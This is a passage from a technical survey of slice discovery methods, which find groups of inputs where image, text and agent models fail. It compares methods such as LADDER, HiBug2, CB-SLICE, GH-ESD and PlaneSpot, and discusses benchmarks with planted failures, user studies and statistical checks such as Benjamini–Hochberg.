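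It also returns the training examples that most harm the classifier's performance on a slice. In an analysis of an ImageNet classifier, one slice mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The harmful training images came from various classes, but all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. An embedding based on appearance or captions would probably not have grouped snakes with clocks.

In another test, Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or a blur to all the training X-rays from one age group. About 80% of the most harmful examples for the resulting failure slices carried the added mark. InfEmbed doesn't name its slices, so a person still has to notice what these images have in common. It also needs the model's parameters and training data, so unlike Domino, it can't examine a model that is available only through an online interface.

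### Asking a language model what the errors lack

Domino finds a slice first and then picks a phrase for it. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, start with text and use it to decide which slices to test:

1. Convert the classifier's features into the embedding space of an image-text model such as CLIP.
2. Within a class, subtract the average of the misclassified images from the average of the correctly classified ones.
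3. Retrieve the 100 or 200 captions or report sentences that best match this difference.
4. Ask a language model which attributes the classifier may depend on, and have it write several sentences describing each attribute.
5. Score every image by its similarity to those sentences. If the images with low scores have an error rate at least 10 percentage points above that of the class, return them as a slice.

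The slice is thus defined by a missing attribute, which suits the chest-drain problem. For collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, which the language model (GPT-4o) proposed as an attribute. The classifier correctly identified about 98% of collapsed lungs with a tube and 31% of those without. The sentences came from a separate collection of X-ray reports, so the X-rays under study didn't need reports of their own.

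The size of the gap is uncertain. In their repair experiment, Ghosh and colleagues report 60.3% accuracy for a standard model on patients without tubes. The 31% figure seems to be based on LADDER's similarity scores, which may select a somewhat different set of patients.

LADDER can also use records that contain no description of the image. When GPT-4o received the records attached to mammograms, it proposed the patient's age and a setting for how the file stores brightness. The classifier's accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and by 10 points between the two values of the brightness setting.

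The attribute must appear in the text, and the language model must identify it as relevant. Ghosh and colleagues also tried descriptions generated by image-reading models. On everyday photographs, these worked about as well as captions, but on chest X-rays they worked less well than real reports.

### Tagging every image and checking the combinations

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) reverses Domino's order. A GPT model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as colour, clutter and sharpness. It lists possible values for each attribute and tags every image. HiBug2 then measures the classifier's performance on combinations of tags, so every slice has a description from the start.

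The number of tag combinations grows very quickly, but adding a tag to a slice can never add images to it. If only eight images show a white bear indoors, no more than eight can show a white bear indoors at night. HiBug2 therefore drops any slice with fewer than 10 images, along with all its subdivisions. For combinations of four attributes, this and other shortcuts made the search about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

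The search still returns too many slices to inspect one by one. In a task with five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, Chen and colleagues found 1,086 error slices for one image network, 499 for CLIP and 384 for another image-text model. For a small model that locates people's joints, they found 11,357. Many of these slices overlap.

Some error slices are probably due to chance. HiBug2 counts a slice as an error slice if its accuracy is at least 20 points below average. Suppose a classifier is right 78% of the time on every kind of image. A random slice of 10 images would qualify if it had five or more mistakes, which would happen about 5% of the time. With 10,000 candidate slices of this size, we would expect nearly 500 false alarms.

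The slices as a whole are still useful for repairing the model. Adding 500 images chosen from the worst slices raised accuracy on the bears from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%. HiBug2 can also predict possible failures that the validation data don't contain, by replacing a tag in a known error slice with a similar one. Performance on these predicted slices was lower than average by 7.6% for image classification and 64.6% for object detection.

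Chen and colleagues also checked whether different models fail on the same slices. Among four object detectors, the worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86%, but among three bear classifiers by only 31%. They suggest that the detectors share failures because some objects are inherently hard to detect, while the classifiers' failures depend more on their training data. Comparing several models could therefore help separate difficult images from learned shortcuts, although models trained on similar data may also share a shortcut.

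### Building slices from the classifier's own concepts

A tag can be accurate but unrelated to why the classifier failed. In May 2026, Konforti and colleagues addressed this problem with CB-SLICE, which works on concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts named concepts, such as "webbed feet" or "water background", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Every error must therefore come from a wrongly predicted concept or from how the model combines the concepts.

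CB-SLICE first switches each concept on or off and picks those that change the class predictions most. It then clusters the misclassified images by the model's scores for these concepts, favouring clusters in which both the true and the predicted concepts agree. It names each cluster using the concepts whose change would most affect which cluster an image belongs to.

This can reveal a cause that the usual group labels hide. In one slice of landbirds on water, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, so the wrong size pushed the prediction towards waterbird. The model classified about 80% of all landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone didn't explain these errors.

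In other slices, the model identifies the concepts correctly but predicts the wrong class. Konforti and colleagues built a task in which the model adds two handwritten digits, and coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red. The model recognised both digits in the uncoloured pairs but often got the sum wrong, because it had rarely seen that combination of concepts. More examples of the rare combination might correct this error, whereas a misread digit calls for more varied examples of that digit.

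The next table shows each method's precision-at-10 on the same concept bottleneck models, which were trained in two stages. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, with the cats usually indoors and the dogs usually outdoors.

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72% | 22% | 20% | 78% |
| CelebA (men or women) | 63% | 49% | 55% | 92% |
| MetaShift | 70% | 83% | 60% | 82% |
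| Sum of two digits | 44% | 17% | 50% | 95% |

CB-SLICE's advantage over Domino on Waterbirds is larger for whole slices than for the top ten images. In the best-matching slices, 70% of CB-SLICE's images belonged to the minority group, compared with 17% of Domino's. This is partly because CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified images.

But the comparison gives CB-SLICE a large advantage, because the concept lists already contained the attributes that define the failure groups. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues added the background to 112 concepts describing the birds, and for the digits they added "red". They acknowledge that the method may work less well with incomplete or noisy concepts. A hospital whose list didn't include chest drains couldn't expect CB-SLICE to name them. The hospital would also have to use a concept bottleneck model, because the slices explain that model and not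 one the hospital may already use.

### When the failure is one object in the picture

An object detector might find eleven cars in a street scene and miss the twelfth, which is behind a tree. If we label the whole image as an error, we lose track of which car caused it. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyses each detected, missed or falsely detected object separately.

A language model proposes hypotheses in full sentences, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". Some come from its general knowledge and others from descriptions of regions in the images. A second model, which can read images, looks at the marked region and answers whether the hypothesis applies. GH-ESD turns the model's raw scores for the two answers into a number between 0 and 1:

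$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

If "yes" scores two units higher than "no", $c$ is 0.88. GH-ESD accepts the hypothesis if errors become more frequent as $c$ rises over at least part of the range above 0.5. In the published examples, the hypothesis about dumpsters that look like trucks passed this test, while the one about very distant cars failed because the error rate showed no consistent trend.

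A sentence can express relationships that are hard to capture with separate tags. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't show that a person is blocking the view of the bicycle. To test whether this matters, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from about 12,000 images. Three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection failure, and annotators matched individual errors to them. GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 73%, compared with 63% for HiBug2 and 28% for a version of FACTS adapted to this task.

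GH-ESD returned only 102 slices, while HiBug2 returned 3,666. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 74% of GH-ESD's slices to be related to a known failure, against 36% of HiBug2's, but the same model had also generated GH-ESD's hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues also removed all errors outside the defined failure groups, which makes the search easier than it would be in practice.

Most of GH-ESD's performance came from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses based on that knowledge scored 62% on their own, while those derived from the images scored 21%. GH-ESD may therefore be less useful for finding a shortcut specific to one dataset or hospital, because a language model is less likely to generate that hypothesis from general knowledge.

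Zhang and colleagues also list precision-at-10 for image classifiers, using the same datasets and measure as FACTS. The numbers after NICO++ are correlation strengths.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ 75% | NICO++ 90% | NICO++ 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 100% | 90% | 24% | 25% | 27% |
| FACTS | 100% | 90% | 56% | 60% | 62% |
| LADDER | 86% | 85% | 32% | 52% | 54% |
| GH-ESD | 100% | 100% | 64% | 66% | 69% |

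Ghosh and colleagues found LADDER ahead of Domino and FACTS in their own tests, so LADDER's rank seems to depend on the set-up. Waterbirds and CelebA are now too easy to distinguish the best methods by this measure. On NICO++, GH-ESD is only 6 to 8 points ahead of the much simpler FACTS, and GH-ESD uses newer and larger models.

Methods with the same precision can also differ greatly in how much their slices help repair a classifier. When Zhang and colleagues retrained CelebA classifiers using the slices, worst-group accuracy was 82.7% with Domino's and 60.0% with FACTS's, although both methods have 90% precision in the table.

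### Text classifiers and language-model agents

InfEmbed doesn't depend on images, and Wang and colleagues also applied it to a news classifier with 93% accuracy. One slice contained 45 business articles, all of which the classifier had classified as world news, perhaps because they mentioned foreign countries. Another contained 139 articles about technology companies. Most of these were labelled "science and technology" but classified as "business", and many of the labels may be wrong.

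*AIA2* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) builds slice discovery into the training of text classifiers. For each text, the method joins an embedding from a separate language model to the classifier's predicted probabilities. It then links texts that are close in this combined space and divides the resulting network into communities, without needing a fixed number of clusters.

AIA2 then looks for labels that are rarer in a slice than in the whole dataset. If few reviews of one company have a low rating, the classifier might learn to associate the company's name with high ratings. A language model rewrites the hardest low-rated reviews in that slice to create more training examples. After further training, AIA2 repeats the process with new slices.

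The slices partly matched the groups recorded in the data. Agreement ranged from 0.27 to 0.64 across four datasets, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The next table compares worst-group accuracy on the three classification datasets. In the random version, Rao and colleagues replaced the slices with random ones of the same sizes.

| Method | Disaster tweets | Company reviews | Hate speech |
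|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 68.7% | 79.4% | 52.0% |
| GEORGE | 70.4% | 78.8% | 56.4% |
| Group DRO | 71.5% | 76.7% | 54.9% |
| AIA2, random slices | 70.8% | 80.0% | 55.2% |
| AIA2 | 71.8% | 80.9% | 57.7% |

The discovered slices add a modest 0.9 to 2.5 points over random ones. AIA2 also does not name its slices. It treats a label's local shortage as a problem to correct, but the shortage might reflect a real difference (perhaps the company is good).

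Developers of systems that use language models to carry out longer tasks often want to know what became worse after an update. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that fixes software bugs, on a benchmark of 500 real issues. It describes each attempt by ten measurements from the agent's logs, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how often the tests failed.

CASPER searches for a way to divide the issues so that each slice contains similar behaviour and mostly the same outcome, success or failure. It starts with random divisions, then repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. After an update, developers run a few issues from each slice, and CASPER ranks the slices by how likely they are to have become worse.

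| Change to the agent | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the four updates improved the average while making some slices worse. Muse and colleagues count a slice as worse if its failure rate rises at all. With 500 issues in 52 slices, the average slice has fewer than ten issues, so one more failure can make it count as worse. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

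CASPER ranked the slices that got worse higher than a random order did. Its slices also had more consistent outcomes than those from two standard clustering methods, which is less surprising because consistency is one of the goals of its search. The slices describe how the agent worked, not what the issues were about, so a developer still has to find out what the issues in a failing slice have in common. One of the ten measurements compares the agent's edits with the accepted fix, so it can be used only for bugs that someone has already solved.

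## How often do discovered slices match a model's real failures?

In the main test, the best slice discovery method found 88% of planted failures in simple drawings but only 48% in photographs. In a separate study, people described slices from a network with no planted failures. Their descriptions were right about half the time for one method and about three quarters of the time for another.

### Why we need to know every failure

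Most of the scores in the last two sections depend only on the slice that best matches a known failure. If a method returns ten slices and one matches landbirds on water, these scores are the same whether the other nine are false alarms or real, unrecorded failures.

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on sums of two handwritten digits, where they had set up two failure groups. One slice matched neither group and contained images in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2. This looks like a real failure, but they could judge slices outside the two groups only by eye.

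We can't measure recall from a partial list of a model's failures. If a model has six failures and we know of two, a method that finds both may still have missed the other four. A complete list is impractical because it would require checking the model on every describable group in a large photograph collection. Chen and colleagues write that error slices have no ground truth and that they found no standard way to evaluate methods for finding them.

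Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* by generating the images themselves. Their benchmark, SpotCheck, consists of drawings of squares, rectangles, circles and text, and the classifier must detect whether a drawing contains a square. Six to eight features vary within each dataset, such as the square's colour or whether there is a circle.

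A planted failure is a combination of five to seven features, for example an orange, striped square with text on a speckled background. Plumb and colleagues mislabel every training image with this combination, so the network learns to get these images wrong. The test labels are all correct. Because they know every feature that varies, they can check that the network has the intended failures and no others. Its accuracy was about 99% outside the planted groups and close to zero inside them.

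### Discovery rate and false discovery rate

Let $S_1, \dots, S_M$ be the true failures and $\hat{S}_1, \dots, \hat{S}_K$ the slices that a method returns. A returned slice belongs to a true failure if enough of its images come from that failure:

$$\frac{|\hat{S}_k \cap S_m|}{|\hat{S}_k|} \ge \lambda_p.$$

The method finds failure $S_m$ if the slices that belong to it together contain at least a fraction $\lambda_r$ of the images in $S_m$. The discovery rate is the share of true failures that the method finds. The false discovery rate is the share of returned slices that belong to no true failure.

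Suppose a classifier fails on 100 images of zebras and 100 of elephants with people, and a method returns four slices:

| Slice | Images | Zebras | Elephants with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 42 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 0 | 54 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 3 |

With both thresholds at 0.8, slices 1 and 2 belong to the zebra failure and together contain 87 of its 100 images, so the method has found it. Only 60% of slice 3 is elephants with people, which is below the threshold. The discovery rate and the false discovery rate are both 50%. If we lower both thresholds to 0.5, slice 3 counts as well, so the discovery rate rises to 100% and the false discovery rate falls to 25%.

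Plumb and colleagues let several slices count towards one failure because a person can combine them. If one slice shows zebras with people and another shows zebras without people, a user can conclude that the model fails on zebras whether or not people are present.

These rules are stricter than most of the scores reported so far. GEORGE's best cluster for waterbirds on land had 91% recall but 19% precision, so it would count as a false discovery at either threshold.

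### PlaneSpot: clustering a two-dimensional map

Plumb and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, PlaneSpot, which works on one class at a time:

1. Compute the classifier's penultimate-layer features for every image in the class.
2. Use scvis, a tool originally made for identifying types of cell, to place each image on a two-dimensional map, with similar images close together.
3. Give each image a third coordinate, the probability that the classifier assigns to the class, multiplied by a weight $w$.
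4. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these three numbers, choosing the number of clusters with a criterion that penalises extra ones.
5. Rank the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

The third coordinate, which Plumb and colleagues call confidence, is the probability of the true label, since every image belongs to the same class. PlaneSpot therefore needs labelled images, as Domino does. It ranks clusters by the number of errors times the error rate, which favours large groups of errors. A cluster with 20 errors in 40 images scores 10, while one with 8 errors in 10 images scores 6.4.

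PlaneSpot seems to work better with few dimensions. On 50 separate SpotCheck models, its discovery rate was 85% with a two-dimensional map and 86% with four dimensions, but only 53% with sixteen. The method used to make the map also matters, since principal component analysis, a simpler way to reduce features to two dimensions, gave a rate of 70%.

### Discovery rates on drawings and photographs

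Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot, Domino, Spotlight and Barlow on 100 SpotCheck models with one to three failures each. Barlow is a 2021 method that divides images with a decision tree. Each method could return up to ten slices.

They then planted failures in classifiers that detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The failures were groups such as zebras or elephants with people. They also ran a smaller test on bird photographs from another collection, OpenImages, with single species as the failures. The table shows the average rates.

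| Method | Drawings: discovery | Drawings: false discovery | COCO: discovery | OpenImages: discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% | 39% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% | 56% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% | 61% |

Discovery rates were much lower on COCO, even with looser thresholds (0.5 instead of 0.8). The OpenImages test was easier still, requiring a method to recover only 30% of a failure's images. There are no false discovery rates for photographs because these classifiers probably have natural failures too, and nobody has a complete list of them.

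The false discovery rates for drawings are probably lower than what a user would see. Plumb and colleagues excluded models for which a method found no failure. For the other models, they counted only as many of the top-ranked slices as the method needed to reach its discovery rate, so someone who looked through all ten slices could see more false alarms.

PlaneSpot has the highest discovery rate in every column, but its inventors also designed the benchmark. However, they tuned all four methods on a separate set of drawings. Its lead on photographs is also modest, with standard errors of about 5 points each for PlaneSpot and Domino.

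Spotlight beat Domino on drawings, but Domino did much better on COCO. This is probably partly because Domino uses CLIP, which was trained on web images and so represents photographs better than drawings of squares. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the classifier's own features instead, its discovery rate on drawings rose from 64% to 80%.

### Several failures, narrow failures and settings

When a model had more failures, all four methods found a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. The models in Domino's original benchmark each had one planted failure, so its results may be too optimistic for models with several.

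The method often missed a failure because it had merged it with another. On average, 57% of the images in a failure that PlaneSpot missed were in slices that combined several failures. Plumb and colleagues looked at the maps for the ten models where this was most severe. In eight of them, the failures were easy to tell apart by eye. The features therefore contained the information needed to separate the failures, but the clustering didn't use it, and a person looking at the map might do better.

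Merged or missed failures can also undermine a repair. Plumb and colleagues cite work in which correcting one failure often made the model worse on others. A developer who doesn't know about those other failures won't check whether they got worse.

Narrow failures are also harder to find. In the drawings, each additional feature roughly halves the number of matching images, so a failure defined by seven features has about a quarter as many images as one defined by five. Every method except Spotlight found fewer of the narrow failures. On COCO, all four methods were worse at finding failures defined by two objects, such as elephants with people, than those defined by one. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a COCO model had a single broad failure, but PlaneSpot did better when it had several.

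The results also depend heavily on each method's main setting. Plumb and colleagues tried several values on 20 models that they kept for tuning:

| Method | Setting | Discovery rates |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Minimum size of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% | 49%, 88%, 88%, 48% |
| Domino | $\gamma$ of 5, 10, 15, 20 | 48%, 72%, 70%, 60% |
| PlaneSpot | $w$ of 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 57%, 95%, 88%, 87% |
| Barlow | Tree depth of 3, 7, 11 | 7%, 36%, 48% |

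A poor choice of setting can lower the discovery rate by more than the difference between methods. Someone searching for unknown failures can't use the discovery rate to tune the setting, because calculating it requires knowing the failures. There may not be a single best setting. Spotlight's two middle settings have the same average discovery rate, but they differ considerably in how well they find failures of different widths.

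### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

A real dataset is unlikely to have the wrong label on every image of one kind. Plumb and colleagues tried more natural ways to make networks fail on chosen groups of drawings, but these were unreliable. When they mislabelled only half of the images in those groups, 36 of 50 networks learned all the intended failures. With 30% mislabelled, only five did. When they left the groups out of the training data, no network learned the failures, because the networks could still recognise squares in combinations they had never seen.

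Mislabelling every image in a chosen group may make the group easier to find. A network has to tell those images apart from all others to reproduce the wrong labels, so its features probably separate them. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggested that this may not hold for natural failures on rare images. If it doesn't, SpotCheck may favour methods that use the classifier's own features, including PlaneSpot.

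Natural failures also may not form a single cluster. Plumb and colleagues made PlaneSpot's map for classifiers whose failures earlier researchers had reported. Blond men were easy to see on the CelebA map. But frisbees without dogs or people looked more like scattered outliers than a cluster, and ties without people formed several separate groups, one of them cats wearing ties. A Gaussian mixture could easily miss the frisbee failures and split up the tie failures.

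Zhang and colleagues came closer to a complete list of natural failures with their object-detection benchmark. Its errors came from several models, and matching them to the experts' definitions took 1,500 hours of annotation. Zhang and colleagues removed all errors that fit none of these definitions, so the listed failures are the only ones left to find.

This allowed them to estimate recall. According to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GH-ESD's slices covered 90% of the listed failures and HiBug2's covered 71%. But the list contains only failures that three experts noticed. If the experts overlooked a kind of failure, its errors are no longer in the test, so the benchmark can't show whether a method finds failures that experts miss.

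Other recent work combines or adapts these approaches. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* first adds artificial marks to medical images, which creates subgroups with known performance, and then tests the methods on real data. *EvalTree* (2025) applies planted failures to language models. For each of two sets of test questions, it lists ten weaknesses and simulates a model that has exactly those. The model answers a question correctly with probability

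$$p \times d^m,$$

where $m$ is the number of weaknesses that apply to the question. With $p = 0.8$ and $d = 0.5$, a question affected by two weaknesses has a 20% chance of a correct answer.

*EvalTree* measures precision as the share of a reported weakness's questions that fall under any of the ten true weaknesses, so a method loses no precision by merging two of them. In SpotCheck, the merged slice might belong to neither, so high scores on the two benchmarks aren't equivalent.

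### Do people draw the right conclusions from a slice?

Before acting on a slice, someone usually has to work out what its images have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, a 2023 paper by the four researchers behind SpotCheck, studied this step. They trained an ordinary network on COCO without planting any failures. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four slices from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot. For comparison, they made four sets of randomly chosen errors per object, bringing the total to 60 slices.

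Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each saw 12 slices, with 20 images per slice. For each slice, they described a group on which they thought the network did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. This produced 180 hypotheses, three for every slice.

To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs similar to the description, then selected up to 40 that matched it, without knowing which method had produced the slice. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object.

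| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, came second here, although it led in their benchmark. The 35% for random errors means that people can sometimes identify a real failure just by looking through mistakes.

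Participants said that their description fitted about 13 of the 20 images in a Domino or PlaneSpot slice, compared with 9 of 20 random errors. This made the slices look convincing, but descriptions that fitted more images were not more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

Participants often disagreed about what a slice showed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. One person's interpretation is therefore weak evidence of what a slice contains. The participants knew about machine learning but had no special knowledge of the images, so a radiologist looking at X-rays might interpret slices differently.

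### When a slice contains only the mistakes

A coherent slice can be misleading because the methods select images partly for being misclassified. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate on images of zebras with people. If a method returns only the 10% of these images that the classifier gets wrong, a person looking at the slice would naturally conclude that the classifier can't recognise zebras when people are present, even though it usually can.

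This can happen even when the slice includes some correct predictions. Suppose the model misclassifies 10 of 100 such photographs, and the method returns all 10 errors along with 9 of the 90 correct predictions. Accuracy in the slice is 9/19, or 47%, far below the 90% accuracy across all 100 photographs.

A high error rate within a slice is therefore weak evidence about how the classifier performs on the group the slice seems to represent. This is most obvious for methods like CB-SLICE that cluster only misclassified images, since all of their slices have zero accuracy. Raising Domino's $\gamma$ carries the same risk because it favours slices with more errors.

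### Checking a slice on new images

To find out whether a group is really difficult, we need examples that weren't chosen because the classifier got them wrong. Plumb and colleagues therefore recommend writing a description of the slice and testing the classifier on new images that fit it. The names Domino gives its slices need the same check. The description must be clear enough for someone else to apply. "Tennis rackets without people" works, but "small tennis rackets" is too vague. Whoever collects the images shouldn't know which ones the classifier gets right.

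They tried this on a classifier that recognises tench, a kind of fish. Earlier researchers had found that it relied on the hands of people holding the fish, which suggested that it would fail when nobody was holding one. PlaneSpot's map suggested that the real difficulty was tench underwater. Plumb and colleagues collected 40 pictures of each kind from Google Images:

| Kind of picture | Correct |
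|---|---|
| Tench held by people | 40 of 40 |
| Tench in a net | 39 of 40 |
| Tench underwater | 35 of 40 |

The classifier did almost as well on tench in a net as on tench that people were holding, so the original description was too broad. The evidence that underwater pictures are harder is weaker. If they were no harder than pictures with people, there would still be about a 3% chance that all five errors in those two rows would be on underwater pictures.

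Forty images give only a rough estimate. If the classifier gets a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ new images right, an approximate 95% interval for its true accuracy on the group is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

If the classifier gets 24 of 40 images in a group right, its estimated accuracy on the group is 60%, with an interval from about 45% to 75%. If its overall accuracy is 80%, the group is probably harder than average, but the gap could be anywhere from 5 to 35 points. If its overall accuracy is 70%, we can't tell whether the group is harder. Halving the interval's width would take 160 images, and finding that many in a group that makes up 1% of the data means looking through about 16,000.

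The user study required only 15 matching photographs to test a hypothesis, so some of its verdicts are probably wrong. Suppose the network recognises 80% of giraffes but only 50% of those in one group. With 15 photographs from that group, it has a 30% chance of getting at least nine right, and the study would then count a correct hypothesis as incorrect.

The method of finding new images can matter even more. When the researchers searched for "a photo of broccoli", CLIP favoured clear, typical pictures. The network got 88% of the top 100 right, compared with 58% of all broccoli photographs. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation in two other ways. The first compared the matching photographs with all photographs of the object. The second also changed the search to favour photographs that fitted the hypothesis better than they fitted the object's name alone.

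| Source of the slice | Main procedure | Compared with all photographs | Changed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All hypotheses | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The order of the methods stays the same, but the share of correct hypotheses ranges from 37% to 68%. Domino might also have an advantage because it forms its slices with CLIP, the same embedding that the researchers used to find the test photographs. These photographs came from the collection that the methods had already searched, so some may have been in the slices themselves. Newly collected images would avoid this overlap.

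### Testing many slices produces false alarms

If we test 20 slices and none of them is really harder than average, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will still flag at least one with a probability of 64%. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts by calculating a p-value for each slice, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the slice had nothing to do with the errors. It sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $r$ for which

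$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{L},$$

and accepts the first $r$ slices. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted slices below $q$. With 20 slices and $q = 0.1$, the first three thresholds are 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1, we would accept two slices. The third would have passed an ordinary 5% test.

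*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) studied this problem with errors by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Its method, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether a question is long. It divides the questions into two sets and searches the first for properties where the error rate differs greatly between questions with and without the property. To see how large a difference can arise by chance, it randomly reassigns the yes and no labels many times. A property that passes this step must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, in the second set.

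In one analysis of LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference in error rate of at least 10 points in the first set. Only one of these differences stood out from the random reassignments. Questions with a high density of named entities had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest, but the difference was only 5 points in the second set. Selecting the largest of many differences tends to exaggerate its size, even when the effect is real. In a task where Repantis and colleagues had made some questions harder by requiring more steps, the difference fell from 67 points in the first set to 48 in the second.

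JANUS did no better than the standard procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg. With $q = 0.1$ and the same check on the second set, Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six patterns in the constructed task and, like JANUS, none in two public benchmarks. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that any pattern had to be false, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of trials on LongBench v2, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

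Strict checks also miss real failures when there are few examples. Repantis and colleagues simulated searches with 115 to 160 questions and one group that really was harder. When the group's error rate was 15 points higher than that of the other questions, JANUS confirmed the group less than 10% of the time. The gap had to be 36 to 47 points, depending on the number of questions and candidate properties, for JANUS to confirm the group in about 80% of simulations.

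## Do these methods find failures that confidence scores miss?

A classifier gives a confidence score with every prediction, so the easiest way to look for errors is to check the predictions with the lowest scores. Group discovery takes more work, which is worthwhile only if it finds errors that this check misses. It can do so when the classifier makes confident errors that have something in common. The gain depends on how pure the groups are and on whether someone can recognise them without knowing the labels.

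### Confidence, loss and group membership

If a classifier labels a picture of a gull in a forest as a landbird with a probability of 0.97, someone who checks only uncertain predictions will never look at it. The picture's high loss would reveal the error, but computing loss requires the true label, so we can't use it to choose which new predictions to check.

Group discovery uses labelled data to find a region of an embedding space where errors are common. It can then flag any new picture that falls in that region, even if the picture has no label.

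| Signal | True labels needed | The gull in the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | None | Missed |
| High loss | For every example | Flagged |
| Membership of a discovered group | For the data used to find the group | Flagged if the picture falls in the region |

The error cells of the confusion matrix beat Domino on some shortcuts, but computing them also requires a label for every example. So does computing the "confidence" coordinate in PlaneSpot.

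Flagging new pictures is harder when the label is part of the group's definition, because new pictures have no labels. A region of the embedding for waterbirds on land must exclude landbirds on land. That requires telling the birds apart, which is the task the classifier failed at, so the embedding has to represent the bird better than the classifier does. A region that captured only the land background would contain 3,554 of the Waterbirds training images, of which only 56 (1.6%) are waterbirds. Rare subclasses and blurry X-rays are easier to flag because we can recognise them without the label.

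### Checking 100 of 1,000 predictions

In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 1,000 new inputs, and a person has time to check 100. The classifier makes 30 errors, all with high confidence, on a minority group of 50 inputs, and 19 errors on the other 950.

A discovered group flags 100 inputs with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8 for the minority, so it contains 40 minority inputs and 60 others. If errors are as common among the flagged inputs as in the groups they come from, the person will find

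$$40 \times \frac{30}{50} + 60 \times \frac{19}{950} = 24 + 1.2 \approx 25 \text{ errors.}$$

For the confidence ranking, we can assume that the 100 least confident predictions include all 19 ordinary errors and none of the minority errors.

| How the person chooses 100 inputs | Minority errors | Other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Lowest confidence | 0 | 19 | 19 |
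| Discovered group | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Highest loss (needs all 1,000 labels) | 30 | 19 | 49 |

The confidence ranking does better if the classifier is less confident than this on the minority errors. If all 19 ordinary errors are among the 100 lowest-confidence examples, only seven of the 30 minority errors need to be there too. If only 15 of the ordinary errors are there, 11 minority errors are needed.

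The confidence ranking also finds more errors if the discovered group is less pure. A set of 100 inputs must contain at least 30 from the minority to yield more than the ranking's 19 errors. GEORGE's best clusters for groups about this rare had a precision of 14% for blond men, 19% for waterbirds on land and 33% for landbirds on water. With the error rates in this example, only the landbird cluster would beat the confidence ranking.

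The person could also split the reviews between the two methods. If the 50 least confident inputs contain 15 ordinary errors and 50 inputs from the discovered group contain 12 minority errors, the person finds 27 errors in total. This is more than either method finds alone, because the two lists contain different errors.

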